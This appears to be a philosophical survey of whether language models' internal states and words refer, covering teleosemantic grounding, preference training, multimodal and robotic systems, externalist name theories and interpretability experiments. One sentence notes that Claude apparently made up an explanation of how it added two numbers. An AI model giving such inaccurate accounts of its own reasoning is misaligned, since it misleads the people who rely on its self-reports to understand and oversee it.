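The version published in 2026 gives two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

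Hattiangadi and Schoubye seem to go too far when they deny even the first condition, arguing that models trained purely on text have no information about the things words stand for. People write that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange mainly because it is, so a state that reflects their writing also carries some information about the paint. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because they have learned of it from others. A model also learns about things from others, though unlike a person it depends on their reports for everything.

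People can be the cause of a model's states without the content of those states being derived, that is, dependent on people's interpretation. A girl who hears about uranium from her teacher couldn't have had the thought without the teacher, but her thought is about uranium whether or not anyone interprets her.

### Scored against text, scored by people

The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. They argue separately that each of the two main stages of training can establish ultimate functions.

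In basic training, the procedure reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Nothing outside the text appears in this formula. But working out the situation behind a text takes less capacity than learning every wording separately. Their main example is the Othello network, whose internal record of the board helps it predict legal moves. They conclude that the record has the function of tracking the board.

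What a state is about depends on how it was useful. The frog's cells were useful only because they led to more frogs, but nobody thinks they are about offspring. Similarly, even if the board record was useful only because it improved the score on tokens, it need not be about tokens. It improved predictions because it matched the board, and a record of anything else wouldn't have done so unless it had the same structure.

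This reply is less convincing for the bridge. The program that generated the Othello games never made an illegal move, so the transcripts never conflicted with the rules. But people write false things about bridges, and when they do, a state that matches the writing predicts the text better than one that matches the bridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer this reply only tentatively, and expect it to apply mostly in narrow domains with strict rules.

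Their stronger argument concerns the later stage, in which people compare a model's answers. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, the error for a pair of answers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The model gives an answer with probability $\pi$, and gave it with probability $\pi_0$ before this stage. $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reducing this error makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

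If the judges prefer whichever answer is more accurate, the model's success depends on facts about the world. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this stage because of the information they carry, so on this argument they acquire the function of carrying it. The model can still be wrong quite often, as long as it has states whose function is to get things right.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as training on judges' comparisons should determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, because simple animals can have states with content and a complex machine might have none. That answers Grindrod, but judges compare answers on only a limited range of subjects, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature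 probably formed before any judge was involved. If no comparison ever depended on some obscure footbridge, it is unclear what would give the model's state for that footbridge a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains where the judges emphasised accuracy. The same model could then have one state about the Golden Gate Bridge and another that is only about what people write about a footbridge.

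A deeper problem is that the bridge doesn't appear in the second formula either, and affects training only through the judges' choices. Suppose the judges check the bridge's length in an encyclopedia with a misprint. Training will then favour the misprinted length, and we could say that the model's state has the function of tracking the real length, the encyclopedia or the judges' approval. Cojocariu argues that the comparison with animals fails here, because a frog with a faulty detector goes hungry without anyone judging it, whereas a language model is selected for adequate language and its link to the world comes from the people who rate it.

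Comparing the model to a schoolchild doesn't answer the objection that its states are about approval. A child's thoughts about volcanoes are about volcanoes, even if the teacher who marks the child's answers is sometimes wrong. But children can already think about things before a teacher marks their work, and the comparison assumes that the model can too, which is what is in dispute. The objection doesn't prove that the states are about approval, but it does mean that the argument works only if the judges usually check the facts and there is a reason to think that the states are then about the world rather than the judges' approval.

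### Images, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that connecting a model to pictures isn't enough to make its states about the world. Their first example is CLIP, a model that learns which captions belong to which images. A photograph of a bridge has a more direct causal link to the bridge than a sentence about it does. But CLIP's training rewards only correct matches between images and captions, so they doubt that its states acquire the function of tracking anything beyond that task.

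This verdict is hard to reconcile with their argument from basic training. If it is efficient for a text model to work out the situation a sentence describes, it should also be efficient for CLIP to work out which bridge a photograph and its caption show. Either both kinds of training can select for states that track the world, or efficiency alone can't explain why only one does.

Other systems, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, add images to an existing language model by learning to translate an image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a system inherits whatever content the language model already had, and that the translation step adds no referential grounding. They say the same of SayCan, in which a language model breaks a spoken request into steps a robot can carry out. Nobody retrains the language model on whether the robot succeeds,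 so connecting it to a robot doesn't change the function of its states.

Training on physical tasks differs from training on text alone. RT-2 learns to turn images and instructions into robot actions that achieve a goal, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post gives Google's Gemini Robotics as a newer example. If an internal state persists because it helps a robot pick up a cup, the state's success depends on the cup. But a robot that learns only to copy recorded movements is scored against those recordings, much as a language model is scored against text. The cup has more influence if the score depends on whether the cup ends up on the shelf.

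The same distinction applies to tools. A chatbot that looks up the length of the Golden Gate Bridge gets better information, but using a search engine doesn't give its internal states a new function, and the web page is still text. Suppose instead that engineers train a model to write programs and reward it when the programs pass automatic tests. Its success then depends on what the programs do rather than on a judge's approval. That would be good evidence that its internal states carry content about programs, but it wouldn't by itself show that they carry content about bridges.

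Tools also make it less clear which system has the content. An agent may combine a language model with a memory, a search engine and a program that runs code. The blog post raises the question of whether the content belongs to the model, to another part or to the whole agent, and suggests that different parts might get their content from different histories. It also raises the possibility that models track things for which people have no concept. The bridge feature might then be about a category that is useful for prediction and includes the Golden Gate, a few of its neighbours and a certain way of writing about fog.

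### How many theories do models satisfy?

Goldstein and Levinstein don't rely on a single theory. They collect five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them:

1. Internal states carry information about the world.
2. The states help to cause the system's behaviour.
3. The system reasons with them in ways that resemble ordinary human reasoning.
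4. Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
5. The states arose through a process of selection.

They support the first two with probes and interventions, especially those on the Othello network. For the third, they cite Musker and Pavlick, who asked GPT-4 whether objects described in stories count as, for instance, a mop. In one story, somebody ties thick cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill. When people classify such objects, they consider what the object was made for, but they give more weight to its physical structure and how someone uses it. GPT-4's judgments followed the same pattern, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it uses a similar causal model.

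For the fourth condition, they describe tests of GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick. The model received grids of zeros with a single 1 and had to describe where the 1 was. After examples that covered only some directions, it could name the others, even in grids of new sizes. It also learned to match colour names with numerical colour codes, and examples with shades of red helped it name shades of blue. Rotated versions of both tasks made it unlikely that the model had memorised the answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite the colour test as a case where success depends on how the world is, although the model receives the codes as text.

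There is also evidence that the states carry information about more than the next token. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, where the current state determines the probability of each symbol. The networks' activations reflected how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. They also contained information that was relevant to later symbols but not to the next one.

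Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because it is unclear whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

Their case is good evidence that the states represent something, but weaker evidence that they represent the world, because content about text could meet most of the same conditions. A state can carry information about typical wording, affect the output, mirror the structure of texts and arise because it improves predictions. The evidence also comes from many different models and states. It would be more persuasive if a single state met all five conditions with the same content about the world. The Othello record comes closest to this.

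### Which readings can an experiment separate?

Researchers can test whether a feature only represents likely next words by keeping the subject fixed while changing the words that should follow. They could describe the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, then ask in one prompt whether it is in California and in another whether it is in Portugal, allowing only "yes" or "no". If suppressing the bridge feature disrupted both answers but didn't affect similar questions about other bridges, the feature would be carrying information that the model can use to choose either answer, rather than being tied to particular next words.

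To test whether a model's states are about the world or about text, researchers need texts that are consistently wrong. They could choose 100 real footbridges that a small model's training text doesn't mention, and write new training texts about them. Guidebooks would give the wrong colour for 20 of the bridges, while records of paint deliveries would imply the right one. To predict both kinds of text, the model would have to keep track of both colours. The researchers would then reward the model for true answers about ten of the misdescribed bridges and ask it about the other ten.

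If the model also switched to the true colours for those ten, and the switch depended on a state it already had, that would suggest that the rewards had selected the state for matching the bridges. The state could still be about what the delivery records say. To test this, the researchers could repeat the experiment with repair logs or letters as the reliable source, and then mix the sources. If one state followed the true colour through all of them, it would still be possible to interpret the state as being about text, but only by listing every source, and only the bridges would explain why those sources agree. Dennett recommends ignoring such far-fetched interpretations.

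No experiment on a network can settle whether the content of its states depends on its history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a trained model and an untrained one whose random starting weights happen to match the trained model's exactly. The two have the same features and respond identically to every prompt and intervention. On their theory, the untrained model's states are about nothing, because no selection gave them a function, though even brief training could begin to supply one. If content depended only on a state's role among other states, the two networks would have the same content. Researchers could use training records to find out which network was trained, but they couldn't use them to settle whether content depends on that history.

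Cojocariu's disagreement is even harder to test. In Cojocariu's view, grounding begins with an organism's experience of the world, as when a cat stalks a mouse, and language only coordinates with that experience. If so, no test in language could distinguish a grounded model from one that has only mastered language very well, and the footbridge experiment would be irrelevant.

Dennett and Fodor could agree on every result and still disagree about the frog. Dennett denies that the frog could believe one thing when all the benefits and drawbacks favour another. Fodor thinks that what a state is about must be a fact independent of anyone's interpretation, and he has the same reason to ask for one about the bridge feature.

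## Can a model's words refer if its states mean nothing?

A machine's output can have meaning even if none of the machine's internal states do. A guidebook can state the length of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the sentence is false if the length is wrong, although nothing in the printing press is about the bridge. The printed words get their meaning from the person who wrote them. An internal state can also have meaning when the output doesn't. A man who is thinking about Paris may cough, and the cough isn't about Paris.

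If a language model is like a printing press, the word "Paris" in its answer could refer to the city even if sceptics are right that none of its vectors mean anything. The model itself still might not refer to Paris the way a speaker does. Most defenders of reference in language models argue only that the words refer.

### Names and their history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare an ant trail with a text message. The ants, crawling through sand, happen to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same words. The trail means nothing, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Yet Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. If a name referred to whoever fits the user's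 beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

Their explanation comes from externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, people who knew Peano used his name, others picked it up from them, and a chain of such uses eventually reached Luke. Hilary Putnam added that people defer to experts, which is why many of us can use the word "elm" to refer to elms even though we can't tell an elm from a beech.

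A model trained on the sentence that Luke read gets the name from the same source as Luke did. Sceptics say that the model receives only strings of symbols, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history of use, which can determine what they refer to even if the model has no access to that history. They think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they leave that question open.

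Kripke's account also requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they got it from, so a person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need any. The intention only has to keep later uses in line with earlier ones. A model's design can do that instead, because engineers build the model to use words as its training texts do. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* calls this strategy needlessly controversial, partly because models learn and use words so differently from people. Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* answers that the claim is about what engineers designed the models to do, not how the models do it.

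Koch's argument works best when a name has one established bearer. If a user asks a model for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, "Napoleon" in the story doesn't refer to the emperor. Koch could say the user has started a new chain, which the model continues. But then training alone doesn't settle which chain a particular "Napoleon" belongs to.

### Do words refer, or only people?

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object that the argument from history covers only names and natural-kind words such as "water". It is unclear which place "here" picks out in a model's output, or which people "us" does, and "democracy" has no object at the start of its chain. They also argue that only people refer, not words, and that a speaker's mental states determine how the speaker uses a word to refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks,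 but in their view the reader treats them differently because he suspects that Luke meant something.

That explains why we read the two differently, but readers can be wrong. Someone who mistook the trail for a message would have the same thoughts as a reader of Luke's text, yet nobody would have told them anything.

Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think this model would obviously have no philosophical importance, even if it were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the trails have no history of use. On the externalist view, only the model trained on Wikipedia would produce a "Peano" that refers to Peano, even if the trails matched Wikipedia letter for letter, as the texts from Earth and Twin Earth match.

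Even Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call mistaken claims in a model's biography of Peano false. They suggest that the text can be about Peano without referring to him. The choice between the two views therefore makes little difference when judging the biography's accuracy.

### Using a name without meeting its bearer

Philosophers have separate theories of how thoughts get their content and how words do. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that training on text gives a model's states mental content, but argues that the model's outputs can still have linguistic content because language users rely on an existing system of meanings.

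One of Grindrod's two arguments uses Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans held that a community shares a body of information about the bearer of each name. Producers have dealings with the bearer and can add to this information, while consumers only use it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the shared practice, mainly to settle which bearer they mean when several share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a proposal that later conversation could settle which bearer is meant.

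The other argument draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who thinks people keep reproducing words because the words do something useful for speakers and hearers. A word keeps this function even if a particular speaker has no matching thought. But a new use of the word has the function only if the function helps explain why someone or something produced it, which rules out the ants' trail. Grindrod also rules out a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it, since the program captures too little of why people use the word. A large language model captures much more, but this is a difference of degree, so this case for meaning without mental content still depends on what the model has learned.

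### The model as a library

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea that models only pass on what people have written. On this view, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and its words have only derivative meaning, inherited from words a person produced. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare.

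Unlike a copier, models also write new sentences. To explain how these can have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald compare two simple programs. One copies single words at random from a library. Each word refers, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be meaningless because the words came together by chance. The other program takes that sentence and replaces the name with another from the library. Its output, "Plato was born in 1564", is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

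For its new sentences to have meaning, a language model must preserve more than grammar, since some grammatical sentences are nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that it preserves intelligibility, so that someone could understand the text by the conventions of its language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish. If this is right, most new sentences can have meaning even when none of the model's internal states have content.

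Lederman and Mahowald's counterexample to the library view is a new name. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If no training text uses the name for him, it can't have inherited its reference from the training data. In a second case, a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names the parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

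The new names might still get their reference from people's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources:

- **People who rate answers during training.** Models without this training can probably coin names too.
- **Designers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) defends a view of this kind, on which a model's outputs have meaning because its designers intended it to produce true sentences. Lederman and Mahowald object that if one team built a model to measure sentence probabilities and another built the same model as a chatbot, only the chatbot's words would have meaning.
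- **Users.** A random program could happen to produce the same prompt, and the new name would still seem to refer.
- **Readers.** Suppose a frog croaks only on nights before rain, and the croak sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak isn't an English word.

The objection about designers is the least convincing. Teleosemantic theories allow two identical networks to differ in content because of their histories, so a defender of these theories could accept that the two teams' models differ in this way.

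### Who is Marion Starlight?

On the usual account, a person who introduces a name intends it to refer to someone. A model's names could refer in the same way if models have intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald note that some theories make intentions easy to have. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students and reads French. The simplest explanation is that it believes Lu is a professor. A detailed account of how the network works wouldn't show that it lacks beliefs, just as neuroscience doesn't show that people lack them.

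But behaviour may not determine whom the new name refers to. Most of the facts about Marion Starlight also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If the name refers to only one of them, something besides these facts must determine which. We could ask the model whom it meant, but it might make up an answer, as Claude apparently did when it explained how it had added two numbers.

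Researchers could instead look for a state associated with Robespierre that was active when the model introduced the name "Marion Starlight". If they replaced it with the corresponding state for Saint-Just, and the model then gave Marion Starlight's birth year as 1767 instead of 1758, the new name would depend on a state that singles out one man. We would still have to explain what makes that state about him. A defender of the library view could answer that the state gets its reference from the old name "Robespierre", for which the new name is only a substitute.

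The picture is harder to explain in this way because its parts have no existing names. Suppose the model draws a house out of text characters and calls the chimney "Plim". To use the name consistently, it has to connect "Plim" with a particular group of those characters, perhaps using the kind of pointer that links people to objects in a prompt. The chimney is itself text, so the sceptic can't object that the model has encountered only text about it.

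### Does meaning require an intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's words have even derivative meaning. They argue that conventions allow many interpretations of any expression, so which one is correct depends on the speaker's intention. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and even which variety of English someone is speaking depends on their intention. The intention can be implicit. It's enough that the speaker has a thought with the right content and that this thought explains the words.

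They argue that models lack such intentions because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, the choice of each token is partly random, and the model uses the same vector for "bat" whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. The last claim is true only of the embedding, since attention then adds information from the surrounding words. Random choice among tokens also doesn't rule out a state that shapes all the likely continuations.

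By their own definition, whether models have implicit intentions is partly an empirical question. Researchers could check whether a state specific to the animal leads a model to write "bat". If it did, and the state were about the animal, the model would have something close to the required intention.

**Deference.** Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Kripke's aardvark example to argue that borrowing a name requires an intention to borrow it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks exposure to a name is enough, but they would also need to show why Koch's substitute for the intention fails. They also argue that if a famous boxer were the main source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", the name would refer to him even when the model tells another Muhammad his credit score. This again assumes that context makes no difference to the vector.

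**Conceptual role.** Suppose a model follows the logical rules for "and", inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of true and false. They conclude that a model's "and" has its usual meaning only if it joins claims, and that a model's outputs aren't claims. The circuit is a good objection to the view that role alone is enough for meaning. But the conclusion that outputs aren't claims relies on their main argument, so it isn't a separate reason to think the outputs are meaningless. They also answer the appeals to deference and role separately, while Block's two-factor theory combines a role with a connection to the world.

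On their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, and this lets them learn from it. They argue against the library view by imagining English*, a language with English grammar but very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, a model trained on English* would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But people who speak English* can understand their own texts, so the example changes what the texts mean while leaving them intelligible. A photocopier would also make identical copies of an English page and an English* page, and each copy would mean what its original means.

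### When does interpretability matter?

These positions give different answers to whether evidence from inside a model could show that its words refer:

| Position | Would evidence about internal states matter? |
|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Hardly, because identical networks can differ in the history of their words |
| Grindrod | Partly, because the model must have learned enough about how people use the words |
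| The library view | Not much for ordinary text, but it could help decide whether a new name borrows its reference from an old one |
| Interpretationism | Only a little, because intentions depend on patterns of behaviour |
| Baggio and Murphy | Yes, because they say that models lack the mental structures people use to refer |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | It could be decisive, if it showed that a state with the right content explains the words |

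If a chain of past use links the name "Peano" to Peano himself, a model's sentence about him can be false. But we can't tell from that history whether the model's internal states conflict with the sentence.
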